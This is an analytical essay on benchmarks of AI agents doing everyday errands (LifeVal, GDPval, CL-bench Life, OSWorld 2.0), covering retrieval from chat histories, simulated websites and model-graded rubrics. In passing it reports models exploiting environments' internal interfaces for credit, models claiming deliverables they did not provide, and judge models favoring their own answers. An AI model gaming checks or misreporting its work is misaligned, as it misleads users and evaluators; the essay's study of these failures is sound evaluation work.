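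The small effect could mean that the old chats contained little that the tasks needed, or that the model failed to find what was there. The fourth condition helps distinguish these explanations by inserting facts from the additional context into conversations. The researchers had already seen that these facts mattered, yet inserting them into conversations reduced performance by about as much as deleting them. The model evidently has trouble with information in old chats, even when the task depends on it.

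The inserted facts were synthetic and each appeared in only one sentence, which may have made them harder to find than real facts. A person with a serious allergy might mention it in twenty chats over two years, giving a search many chances to find it.

The evidence of poor recall comes from the fourth condition, in which the facts were still available and the model did about as badly as when the additional context was deleted. 凤凰网 reads the sharp fall after the deletion as a sign that AI is forgetful, but the model was not given the facts in that condition, so it could not have forgotten them.

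Yang and colleagues then calculated how often the model met individual rubric criteria, using only those for which the writers had named exactly one of three sources.

| Where the writer said the information was | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Past conversations | 33.3% |
| Memories | 47.8% |
| Additional task context | 55.8% |
| Additional task context, after insertion into past conversations | 41.5% |

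The paper calls these figures win rates, but they are unrelated to GDPval's comparisons with human experts. The first three rows cover different criteria, some of which may be harder than others. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because only the location of the information changes, and moving it lowers the rate by 14 percentage points. Yang and colleagues don't report how many criteria are behind each percentage. The first figure is 33.33 percent in the paper, or a third, which could come from a small number of criteria.

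Poor searching can't be the whole explanation, because the model still missed 44 percent of the criteria when the information was in the additional context and it didn't have to search.

The table also fits oddly with the overall scores. If moving the facts into chats lowered scores about as much as deleting them, the model should have met roughly 40 percent of these criteria even with the facts deleted. Yang and colleagues don't give that figure, but it would be plausible if the model could often guess correctly. For example, a rubric might give points for choosing a nanny who doesn't smoke, and a model that didn't know this requirement would often choose one anyway because most applicants don't smoke.

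### Whether the model really found the facts

The researchers checked some of the successes by hand. For criteria that writers had attributed only to past conversations and that the model met every time, they read the records of the attempts to see whether the model had opened the conversations, found the relevant fact and used it correctly, and whether it could have got the information another way.

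In every case, the model could have found the information elsewhere in the task or inferred it from the titles of the conversations. A hypothetical chat titled "Vegan birthday cake for Leo" would reveal a child's name and possibly his diet even if the model never opened it. So these successes don't show that the model retrieved anything from what was said in a conversation, and the 33.3 percent figure may overstate how well it retrieves such information.

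The finding is limited because the researchers reviewed only criteria that the model met on every attempt, which are the ones most likely to have an easy way to reach the answer without the chats. The model may have found facts in the chats for other criteria that it met only some of the time. The review still shows that a writer's label is an unreliable guide to where a model got its information.

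The model searched the chats, including in attempts that failed. Yang and colleagues print one of its search commands, apparently from a task about a graduate student's course registration. It searches the reference files and the conversation history for lines containing terms such as "graduate assistant", "student loan" or "dissertation credits", and shows the first 300 lines of results.

A search like this works only if the person used the same words. If the student had written "my teaching money runs out in May", none of those three terms would match, although that information could determine how many courses the student can afford. The command also searches for "registration", a term so common that chats about car registration or a conference could fill much of the 300 lines. A friend who had heard the remark about money would probably remember it when the student asked for help with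 courses, without having to guess the wording.

Memories avoid some of this trouble because they are short and already separated from the surrounding chat, which may be why the model did better with them. But a memory helps only if ChatGPT saved the right fact months earlier, before anyone knew which errand it would be useful for.

### CL-bench Life, with all the information supplied

LifeVal's experiment doesn't distinguish between a model that fails to find a fact and one that finds it but uses it badly. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University in China, tests the second weakness more directly. It gives the model all the information a task needs, so the model doesn't have to search files, use websites or take any other action. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes it as a companion to CL-bench, an earlier benchmark that uses cleaner, professional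 material.

The 405 tasks cover three kinds of everyday material, with 135 tasks each: conversations, such as group chats and forum threads; notes, reading histories and drafts; and records, such as game logs, purchases and fitness data. In one task, a book club plans a dinner over a long group chat, and the model has to work out the final date and place and who settled the arrangements. In another, the model compares workout logs from before and after an injury to tell which muscles were most affected and whether the person is still recovering.

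Human annotators took this material from private or public sources or created it themselves, and removed sensitive information. They then wrote the tasks and rubrics, spending about 13 hours on each context and its tasks. Unlike LifeVal's writers, they didn't have to use material about their own lives, so the rubrics avoid matters of personal judgment where possible. This makes the rubrics easier to defend but less useful for testing whether a result suits a particular person.

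The ten models tested solved only 13.8 percent of tasks on average. GPT-5.4 came first with 19.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 17.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 16.9 percent. Conversations were the easiest material, at 16.2 percent on average, and fragmented notes and drafts were the hardest, at 12.0 percent. Among the narrower categories, long-term personal records such as fitness logs were the hardest, and no model solved more than 10.4 percent of those tasks.

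These numbers look far worse than LifeVal's. According to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, GPT-5.4 has an average reward of 73.0 percent there. But LifeVal gives credit for part of a task, while CL-bench Life counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and a task has 13 criteria on average. A model that had an 88 percent chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all of them only 19 percent of the time:

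0.88¹³ ≈ 0.19

Real criteria aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can make a model fail several at once, but the calculation shows how much a strict pass mark lowers a score. With a pass mark of 60 percent of the criteria, GPT-5.4 would pass about 77 percent of tasks. The more suitable mark depends on the errand, because a meal plan that misses one preference is still useful, while a benefits application with one wrong figure may be rejected.

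CL-bench Life also tested GPT-5.4 with the personal material removed, leaving only the final question. The model solved 1.7 percent of the tasks. In LifeVal, by contrast, removing the conversations and memories made only a small difference. CL-bench Life is therefore the stronger test of whether a model can use messy personal material.

Its error analysis suggests that models have more trouble understanding the material than noticing it. In 76 to 84 percent of failed answers, depending on the model, the model used the material but misread it or combined it wrongly. In 35 to 45 percent, it ignored something relevant. One answer can contain both errors.

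A characteristic mistake with group chats was misjudging who had authority. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the woman who had set up a chat channel and written its rules as the senior person, although a colleague made the final decisions. An assistant reading a family's messages could make the same mistake by booking the holiday that a teenager suggested most often instead of the one the parents agreed to.

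Length alone doesn't explain the failures either. GPT-5.4 did best on the longest material, solving 23.1 percent of tasks with more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). This is some reason to doubt that room for longer histories would be enough to fix LifeVal's problem with old chats. A model might have the whole history in its prompt and still misjudge which remark matters.

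The paper tested models from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. *VibeLifeBench* (August 2026), an independent test of everyday tasks, still found low scores and large differences between areas of life. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the seven models it tested, averaged 51.1 on shopping tasks but only 21.8 on organizing team-building events. *VibeLifeBench* also tests whether an agent takes the initiative and keeps going as circumstances change, so its low scores can't be attributed to poor use of personal context alone. Scores also varied noticeably between runs of the same task, which is a problem for someone who plans to ask only once.

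## The simulated websites and accounts in which the model acts

In many LifeVal errands, the model has to find the right facts in someone's chats and then use them in a simulated inbox, account or booking site.

### One attempt from start to finish

Suppose a man asks the model to send his latest blood test results to a new doctor and book a first appointment. This example is invented, but the order of events follows Yang and colleagues' description.

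1. OpenAI loads the starting state. The man's simulated inbox contains the email with his results, and the clinic's simulated website has free appointments on three days.
2. The model receives the request, along with the man's past conversations, memories and files.
3. The model acts. It opens the email, saves the attachment and looks up the doctor with a browser that searches a stored copy of the web. It then writes to the doctor and fills in the clinic's booking form.
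4. The attempt ends when the model gives its final answer. OpenAI stops any attempt that reaches eight hours, and a model can also run out of tokens before it finishes.
5. Software compares the data behind the simulated sites at the start and at the end. Here it should find one new message in the sent folder and one new appointment.
6. An automated grader receives this comparison, the model's answer and any files the model made.

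Of the five models OpenAI tested, only GPT-5.2, the oldest, ran out of tokens, so some of the improvement since then comes from newer models reaching the end of the task.

The comparison in step 5 exposes false claims of success, but it is less useful against unwanted changes. If the model also cancelled the man's dentist appointment, the change would appear in the record. But the grader scores the rubric's criteria one by one, so the mistake might not lower the score unless the rubric's writer had included a criterion about it.

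A model can sometimes get credit by exploiting the environment instead of doing the errand, and LifeVal gives an attempt zero if an additional grader detects this.

### GDPval's simpler workspace

GDPval uses a much simpler environment. The model works on up to 38 reference files in a container, an isolated workspace where it can run code and create files. The model has no accounts to change and nobody to write to, so graders need only the deliverable to judge its work. They can also see when a file is missing, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 often promised a deliverable but didn't provide one.

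Even in this simple workspace, the setup affects the same model's score. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work, partly by turning finished pages into images and looking at them. GPT-5 then inspected its deliverables this way in 97 percent of attempts, up from 15 percent. The stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

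The setup also differed between companies. The researchers ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer interface so it could use a feature for creating files, while OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code. This seems fair, since each model got tools that suited it, but it means GDPval compares models together with their tools.

### Why OpenAI doesn't use real websites

Testing five models once on each of LifeVal's 169 tasks takes 845 attempts, and OpenAI ran several per task. On live websites, these attempts could produce hundreds of false benefits applications and nursery enrolments, and purchases that someone would have to pay for and cancel. In a simulated environment, OpenAI can erase everything after each attempt and start again with the same inbox.

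The other reason to simulate websites is repeatability. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, also uses its own copies of websites. XLANG Lab wanted to avoid page layouts that change, defenses against automated visitors, and account histories that nobody could recreate. If a shop redesigned its checkout between tests of two models, the second model might score lower because of the redesign.

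LifeVal achieves this only in part, because pages in its stored copy of the web can change between runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can shift scores on tasks that need browsing or up-to-date information. They say the simulated sites greatly reduce the problem, since most of the model's web activity goes through them, but they don't report how many tasks still depend on pages that can change or how much the scores vary.

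Suppose a rubric gives points for finding two seats at a show for under $120. A model tested in May finds a page with seats at $95, and a model tested in August finds an updated page that lists the show as sold out. The second model loses points even though it correctly reports that the show is sold out. Testing both models in the same week would remove most of this difference. Yang and colleagues don't say when they ran each model.

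### What the copies leave out

A company's defenses against automated visitors would spoil a test on its live website, but they would also stop a real agent from booking an appointment there. A high score in a simulated environment without those defenses doesn't show that the agent could use the live site.

Identity checks raise a similar problem. A benefits office may send a code to the applicant's phone or ask for a photo of a passport, and the agent then has to stop and find the applicant. Yang and colleagues don't describe any such checks, or anyone who answers the model's questions or negotiates with it. A real nursery might reply two days later that the place has been taken, or ask for a vaccination record before discussing a place. An eight-hour limit rules out a two-day wait unless the environment speeds up time.

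A simulated payment spends no real money, so it doesn't test whether a user would trust the model with theirs. This could affect the scores of OpenAI's more careful models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. Yang and colleagues report that Astra fails to complete a required action more often than earlier models, and they connect this with its being their "most aligned model yet". If Astra stops to ask for approval before a $900 payment and nobody is there to give it, it loses points for behavior that many customers would want. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the failures happened this way, and some may have been ordinary failures to finish.

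### OSWorld 2.0 as a public comparison

*OSWorld 2.0* includes some of what LifeVal's description lacks. Its 108 tasks cover everyday and professional work and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. The model works on a full desktop computer with ordinary software and 31 simulated websites, including email, banking, team chat, insurance claims and visa applications.

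In one task, the model has to claim back an expense for an employee. It follows instructions in a PDF, finds the right amount among messy receipts, and traces the order through the employee's email and bank account. The claim form requires employee details that are in an old report. While the model is working, a new email arrives that changes what it has to do. The records contain an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve, so the model has to ask the employee before it submits the claim.

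The new email and the question to the employee make this closer to real life than a website that only responds to the agent's input. XLANG Lab built a simulated user to answer the agent's questions, using an AI model that draws only on a fixed set of facts about the task. This tests whether an agent asks when it needs to. The agents often guessed instead of asking, and they also missed information that arrived partway through the task.

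The simulated user answers when the agent asks, whereas a busy employee might not reply for days. Its answers may also depend on which model plays the part. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on long tasks, used qwen3.7-plus on OSWorld 2.0 as both the agent and the simulated user, and for part of the scoring. It also let the agent type commands directly into the computer, while most of the official tests allowed only actions such as clicking and typing in windows. Two teams can therefore use the same websites but test their agents under different conditions.

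XLANG Lab scores the computer's final state on about 27 checkpoints per task on average. A program checks most of these, such as whether the claim contains the right amount. Judgments by an AI model account for less than 12 percent of the total score. Scoring the final state lets an agent take any route to the result, as LifeVal's before-and-after comparison does. XLANG Lab also reports separately on whether the agent acted safely, which could catch damage that a list of desired results misses.

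Before a task is accepted, two people independently complete it from start to finish, and several AI agents attempt it. The reviewers look for checks that are too loose or too strict. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the stops, a driving route would pass. A check that is too strict can reject a correct document over a harmless difference in formatting.

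OSWorld 2.0 reflects real people less well than LifeVal does. XLANG Lab's own trained annotators produced about 90 percent of the tasks, often after learning the software from tutorials and reading online discussions. They built a consistent profile for each task, so that dates, amounts and messages agree, but nobody had lived with the outcome for a year. OSWorld 2.0 is therefore better at testing whether an agent can complete long, changing computer work, while LifeVal is better at testing whether the result suits a particular person.

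Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks also use the live web. OpenAI used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access for its published comparison.

### When the test also guides training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task in a simulated environment, software or another model gives the result a score called a reward, and training makes behavior that earns high rewards more likely. LifeVal has tasks, environments and rewards, so OpenAI could use it to train models as well as test them.

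*OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* reports from the announcement that OpenAI has used LifeVal for a year to guide improvements. OpenAI has also trained its models for tasks with browsers, computers and connectors, which link a model to a person's other apps. Yang and colleagues credit this training with the higher scores since GPT-5.2, but they publish no experiment that separates its effect from other differences between the models.

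How much a rise in the score means depends on what OpenAI trained the models on. If it had trained them on the 169 test tasks, a model could have learned that one family's rubric favors the nursery on Elm Street, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it would help another family. Neither the paper nor the Korean account of the announcement contains evidence that OpenAI did this, but Yang and colleagues don't rule it out. They also don't say whether OpenAI collected the rest of the 702 tasks it had planned or, if so, what it used them for.

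Training on similar tasks is much less of a problem, and OpenAI has confirmed in a broad sense that it did this. A model that gets better at filling in forms by practicing, as people do, has gained a useful skill. It is unclear how similar the training was. If the models practiced on the same simulated websites with different requests, they might have learned where the "submit" button is on the benefits site. Part of the rise would then disappear on a real site with a different layout. If they practiced on unrelated sites, the rise would be better evidence of general ability.

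OpenAI could also have used the score to choose between candidate versions of a model. If ten versions would each average 80 percent over many attempts, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 1 point, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 81.5. A company that released that version and published that score would overstate its performance by about 1.5 points on average. Running the version again would correct for lucky attempts, but only new tasks could reveal whether it happens to suit these 169 tasks.

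The sources don't establish that OpenAI chose versions this way. OpenAI has acknowledged using LifeVal to decide on improvements, which has a milder effect of the same sort. A team that studies failures on one set of errands for a year will fix the problems in that set first. If models kept misreading insurance tables, fixing this would help many people outside the test. But errands that no task covers would get less attention, and LifeVal's score could rise faster than the models' ability to help with those errands.

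The same doubt applies to GDPval. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". Also, 220 of GDPval's tasks are public, so any company could train on them, deliberately or by accident. OSWorld 2.0 carries the same risk because its tasks, websites and records of attempts have been released. LifeVal is private, which protects it from training by other companies but not by OpenAI.

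A fresh set of tasks would help settle the matter, and OpenAI has made one for ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test based on known software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent. Because earlier exposure to those flaws might have affected the results, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5 percent. Astra still scored higher than the earlier model, but the drop doesn't prove that exposure had raised the old scores, since the new flaws may simply have been harder. A comparable check for LifeVal would need new writers and unfamiliar simulated websites, with GPT-5.2 and Astra both attempting the new errands.

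## Grading by a model with a rubric or by experts comparing blind

For GDPval, OpenAI asks professionals to grade models' work on tasks from their own occupation. For LifeVal, it has GPT-5.6, which is also one of the models being tested, grade the results with a rubric.

### Experts ranking unlabeled work

A GDPval grader reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison between a model's deliverable and the human expert's counts as a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Graders compare the deliverables as a whole, often considering style and layout as well as correctness, and write down their reasons. According to OpenAI's GDPval announcement, the task writers wrote detailed scoring rubrics to make the grading more consistent, but the win rate comes from the rankings.

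OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three people grade every result, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work for one person.

The graders could sometimes guess which company's model had produced the work. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. Its models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who disliked AI writing could have marked such work down without meaning to.

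Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 29 percent of their ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in about 23 percent they preferred GPT-5's version after all.

### GPT-5.6 marking against a rubric

LifeVal's main grader is GPT-5.6 Sol at a very high reasoning effort. According to Yang and colleagues, it receives the request, the relevant conversations and memories, the tested model's answer and files, the record of changes, and the rubric. OpenAI instructs it to score each criterion separately, using only this evidence. It must check that any files the tested model mentions exist, and it may give credit only for actions the model completed.

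A rubric for the nursery errand might have ten points: three for finding a nursery that opens early enough, two for staying within the budget, two for putting the nut allergy on the form, two for sending the form and one for telling the mother the start date. A model that did everything except send the form would earn 80 percent, even though the mother would still have no nursery place.

The grader has an easier job than the tested model because it gets the relevant conversations, while the model has to search through all of them. But Yang and colleagues don't say that the grader also gets the reference files or the additional task context. Unless OpenAI counts these as part of the request, the rubric has to include any facts from them that the grader needs. For example, a criterion would have to say "lists the penicillin allergy" rather than "lists every allergy in the files".

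The additional grader that gives zero to attempts that exploit the environment is also GPT-5.6. It looks for any use of the simulated sites' internal interfaces, which real websites are unlikely to leave open. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this grader is right. If it wrongly gave zero to one of four attempts that would each have earned 80 percent, the model's score for the task would fall to 60 percent.

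### A high average reward with a low win rate

Suppose a model and a human expert each write five nursery comparisons. For simplicity, assume that the graders always prefer the one in each pair that would earn more points on a rubric.

| Task | Model's points | Expert's points | Graders prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | Expert |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | Expert |
| 3 | 85% | 90% | Expert |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | Model |
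| 5 | 90% | 90% | Neither |
| Mean | 85% | 88% | |

The model's average reward is 85 percent, but it wins only one of the five comparisons, so its win rate is 20 percent, or 40 percent if ties are included. If a hurried expert who earned 70 percent on every task replaced the first expert, the model would win all five comparisons. Its average reward would still be 85 percent because its own work would be the same.

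The average reward depends instead on how demanding the rubrics are. If the writers added an easy criterion to each rubric, such as "replies in English", every model's score would rise. A win rate would stay the same, because the graders would still be comparing the same documents.

### No human score to compare with

Yang and colleagues don't report how well people do on LifeVal, so GPT-6 Astra's 80.6 percent doesn't show whether a person or a paid assistant would do better. They cite human scores for two earlier tests of agents. On WebArena, which uses tasks on websites, people completed 78 percent and the first agents completed 14 percent. On the original OSWorld, people completed 72 percent and agents completed 12 percent.

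People evidently score well below 100 percent on such tests, so a human score for LifeVal could be above or below Astra's. Families who could afford a paid assistant would have good reason to prefer one who scored 95 percent, but if the assistant scored 65 percent, Astra would be doing better by the writers' standards.

The person who wrote a task would be a poor choice for this comparison, because the rubric describes the outcome they wanted. A paid assistant with the same request, files, chats and time limit would be a fairer choice. This would require OpenAI to let a stranger read someone's ChatGPT history, which is a lot to ask even with names removed, but it could do this for a few dozen tasks whose writers agreed.

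A pass rate would also make the average easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), on a test of biology research tasks, reports both a model's average reward and its pass rate, the share of tasks on which it earns at least 70 percent of the points. On 109 of the 750 tasks, OpenAI's specialized model GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than 20 percent of the time. OpenAI explains that a model may find the right evidence and still miss a key constraint. Yang and colleagues publish no pass rate for LifeVal, so its average could come from many nearly complete errands or from a mix of perfect ones and failures.

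### Why use rubrics

The strongest practical argument for LifeVal's method is that it saves time. If OpenAI ran five models four times on each of the 169 tasks, it would have 3,380 attempts to grade, and more if it tried several levels of reasoning effort. At an hour each, grading them would take one person working full time more than a year and a half. A model can grade many attempts at once, so OpenAI can test each new version of a model during development. Using a model also means that a new group of people doesn't have to read the writers' chats for every round of grading.

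Rubrics also make it easier to find out what went wrong. GDPval's graders explain their choices in writing, and OpenAI had to sort these explanations into groups to learn why each model lost. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. In LifeVal, each lost point belongs to a specific criterion, such as putting the allergy on the form. If a criterion is wrong, OpenAI can correct it and grade the old attempts again.

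Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, say that asking a model whether an answer meets one criterion also avoids two known problems with model judges. The order of the answers can affect a judge's choice when it compares two, and judges use numerical scales inconsistently.

Strong models can also apply clear criteria about as well as trained people. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 pairs of an AI output and a criterion, which people had labeled as met or unmet. They measured accuracy with equal weight on met and unmet criteria. Some of the outputs were long records of coding agents at work, which are more like LifeVal attempts than short answers are. On these, GPT-5.4 was the best judge at 89.4 percent, while the human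 annotators averaged 90.5 percent against the final labels. On research reports, the best model reached 94.7 percent and people 94.5 percent.

In one of their examples, a coding agent rightly refused to reveal a secret key, but its refusal mentioned a hidden rule that it was supposed to keep secret. The judge wrongly marked the agent as having kept the rule secret, apparently because the refusal was correct.

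Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on taste or on missing information. LifeVal's rubrics describe what suits one person, so some of their criteria may be harder to apply.

### Seventeen people check the LifeVal grader

To check GPT-5.6's grading, Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to use the same rubrics to grade one attempt by GPT-5.5 at each of 30 tasks. The people's mean grade was 83.61 percent, and GPT-5.6's was 84.20 percent. Across the 30 attempts, the correlation between the mean human grade and GPT-5.6's grade was 0.864, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.

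This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 applies the rubrics much as people do. But it can't show that the rubrics are right, because the people and the model used the same ones. Suppose a rubric gives five points for a tax deduction that the writer isn't entitled to. A person and GPT-5.6 would both mark a model five points too low for correctly leaving it out.

Agreement between model judges can be misleading too. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of making rubrics clearer without using human grades. The clearer rubrics led model judges to agree more with one another, but not more with people.

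OpenAI could test LifeVal's rubrics using GDPval's method: show each writer two finished versions of her errand, without labels or scores, and see whether she prefers the one that earned more points.

The nearly equal means also reveal little about single attempts. If people give two attempts 100 and 60 percent and a model gives them 60 and 100, both means are 80 percent although the grades are reversed. LifeVal's high correlation rules out anything that extreme, but it leaves room for sizable errors. Yang and colleagues don't report how widely the grades varied. If both sets had a standard deviation of 15 points, the differences between the human and model grades would have a standard deviation of about 8 points:

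15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.864)) ≈ 7.8

An attempt that people graded at 80 percent could then easily get 72 or 88 from GPT-5.6. The correlation is uncertain because there are so few attempts, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 0.73 to 0.93.

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks for agents, illustrates how such errors can cancel out. GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks, and human annotators independently checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria. They agreed with 250 of the 278 decisions, confirming 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. If a grader with these error rates passed a model on 80 percent of criteria, about 9 percent of its decisions would be wrong, but the correct pass rate would be almost the same, at 79 percent.

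Grading errors that mostly go in one direction don't cancel out, however many tasks a benchmark has. Three psychologists checked a model's grading for *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents display, and agreed with it on 91.8 percent of rubric items. When they disagreed, it was most often because the model gave full credit for a criterion that they considered only partly met.

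A grader can also do worse on work written by models, which is the only kind LifeVal's grader scores. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the model judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. The researchers also used a stricter test of whether a judge could replace a human grader. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by models.

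Yang and colleagues don't report how well the 17 people agreed with one another, which makes 0.864 hard to interpret. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for a model judge on subjective rubrics. If people's grades for the same errand differ by 15 points, we can't expect a model to match them all.

### How often GDPval's graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues do report how often GDPval's experts agree with each other, and they compare this with the automated grader's agreement with experts. They record a grader's choice as 1 for the model's deliverable, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's choice H and the automated grader's choice A,

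agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

Agreement between two graders is 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. To measure agreement between experts, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a second expert's.

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7 percent of the time on this measure, and experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent, so 50 percent is a better baseline than zero. The automated grader's score is about three quarters of the way from that baseline to the experts' 70.8 percent.

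The experts' figure measures how often people in the same occupation disagree about which document is better, even after an hour on the comparison. Some of this disagreement is probably error, but some may be a difference in taste, as when one lawyer wants a short brief and another wants every relevant case in it. Using three graders for each deliverable averages out part of the disagreement.

These percentages can't be compared with LifeVal's correlation of 0.864. LifeVal's graders score single criteria from the same rubric, so they don't have to decide many of the questions that GDPval's experts weigh when they rank whole documents. One writer has already answered those questions in the rubric, according to their own preferences, so the higher figure doesn't mean that LifeVal has the better grading method.

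OpenAI left 12 of the 220 tasks out of the automated grader's results because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for example when they required internet access. OpenAI has made the grader available to outside researchers but still recommends grading by human experts.

### When GPT-5.6 grades its own work

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged strong OpenAI models. This may be partly because good work is harder to grade, since experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, whose deliverables are harder to tell from a human's. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models, which suggests another cause as well. Patwardhan and colleagues connect the result with evidence that models favor their own answers. Their measure shows how closely the grader agreed with experts, but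 not whether it rated OpenAI's models too high or too low.

They cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied models that chose between two answers. They found that a model's preference for its own answers was related to its ability to recognize its own writing. This result doesn't directly apply to LifeVal, because LifeVal's grader doesn't choose between answers and newer models might behave differently.

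Pombal and colleagues tested whether rubrics remove the bias. They began with tasks on which a program could check every criterion, so they knew when a judge was wrong. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed them:

self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers ÷ error rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though it judged 97 percent of all criteria correctly. A grader can therefore be very accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes in its own favor.

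On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, GPT-5 favored its own answers over other models' by about 4 points out of 100. The reference grades came from a vote among five other models because not every answer had a human grade. Judges favored their own answers much less when grading with rubrics than when choosing between two answers. In a separate test, more reasoning effort did not reduce this self-preference, so LifeVal's very high reasoning setting may not help.

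*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. All eight models favored their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

The other judges in this study were also models, so the study doesn't show which ranking doctors would have preferred. Ranking eight answers is also closer to GDPval's method than to LifeVal's. Still, the study is evidence that LifeVal's grading model favors its own answers in at least one setting.

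The check by 17 people doesn't test this, because it used attempts by GPT-5.5. It gives some evidence about whether GPT-5.6 favors other OpenAI models, since GPT-5.6's mean grade was only 0.6 points higher than the people's. If the grades varied as much as assumed above, that difference would be uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the check can't rule out a small bias.

A small grading bias could matter for the top two models on LifeVal. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 by only 0.6 points, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*. If GPT-5.6 scored its own answers 4 points too high and Astra's accurately, Astra's real lead would be 4.6 points.

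The risk also depends on the criterion. Whether the record of changes contains the enrolment form is a yes-or-no question, and the record has no writing style for a grader to recognize. A criterion such as "explains the choice clearly" leaves more room for bias, and Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on communication than on accuracy. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that putting different models' answers into the same style reduced the bias, which suggests that style is part of the cause. Shared mistakes could also contribute. If GPT-5.6 misreads an insurance rule while doing an errand, it may misread it again while grading, unless the rubric gives the right answer.

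Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, and Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. OpenAI may not want to send people's chats to a competitor, but it could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. In Peng and colleagues' test, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 92.2 percent on research reports, slightly above GPT-5.4, but was about 5 points behind it on the coding records. Repeating the human check with attempts by GPT-5.6 and Astra would be even simpler.

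## What the scores show and how precise they are

The average reward on LifeVal rose from 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, to 80.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About three quarters of that rise came with one release, GPT-5.4.

### Five models at the same reasoning effort

*OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* takes its figures from the data behind OpenAI's charts. All the scores in the table are for the "xhigh" reasoning effort, one step below the maximum. The last column divides each gain by the points the previous model missed.

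| Model | Release | Average reward | Gain, before rounding | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 49.3% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 73.0% | 23.8 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77.4% | 4.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 80.0% | 2.5 | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 80.6% | 0.6 | 3% |

Gains usually shrink as a score approaches 100 percent because fewer points remain, but the slowdown here is larger than that alone would explain. GPT-5.4 earned almost half of the points that GPT-5.2 had missed, while Astra earned only 3 percent of those that GPT-5.6 had missed.

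GPT-5.2 sometimes ran out of tokens and GPT-5.4 didn't, which explains part of GPT-5.4's gain. Yang and colleagues don't report how many points GPT-5.2 lost this way, so the rest of the gain could be anywhere from modest to very large.

### What an average of 80.6 percent can mean

Astra's published average reward of 80.6 percent means it could have fully completed anywhere from none to 80.6 percent of its errand attempts. It would have completed none if every attempt earned exactly 80.6 percent of the points, and 80.6 percent if every attempt earned either all the points or none.

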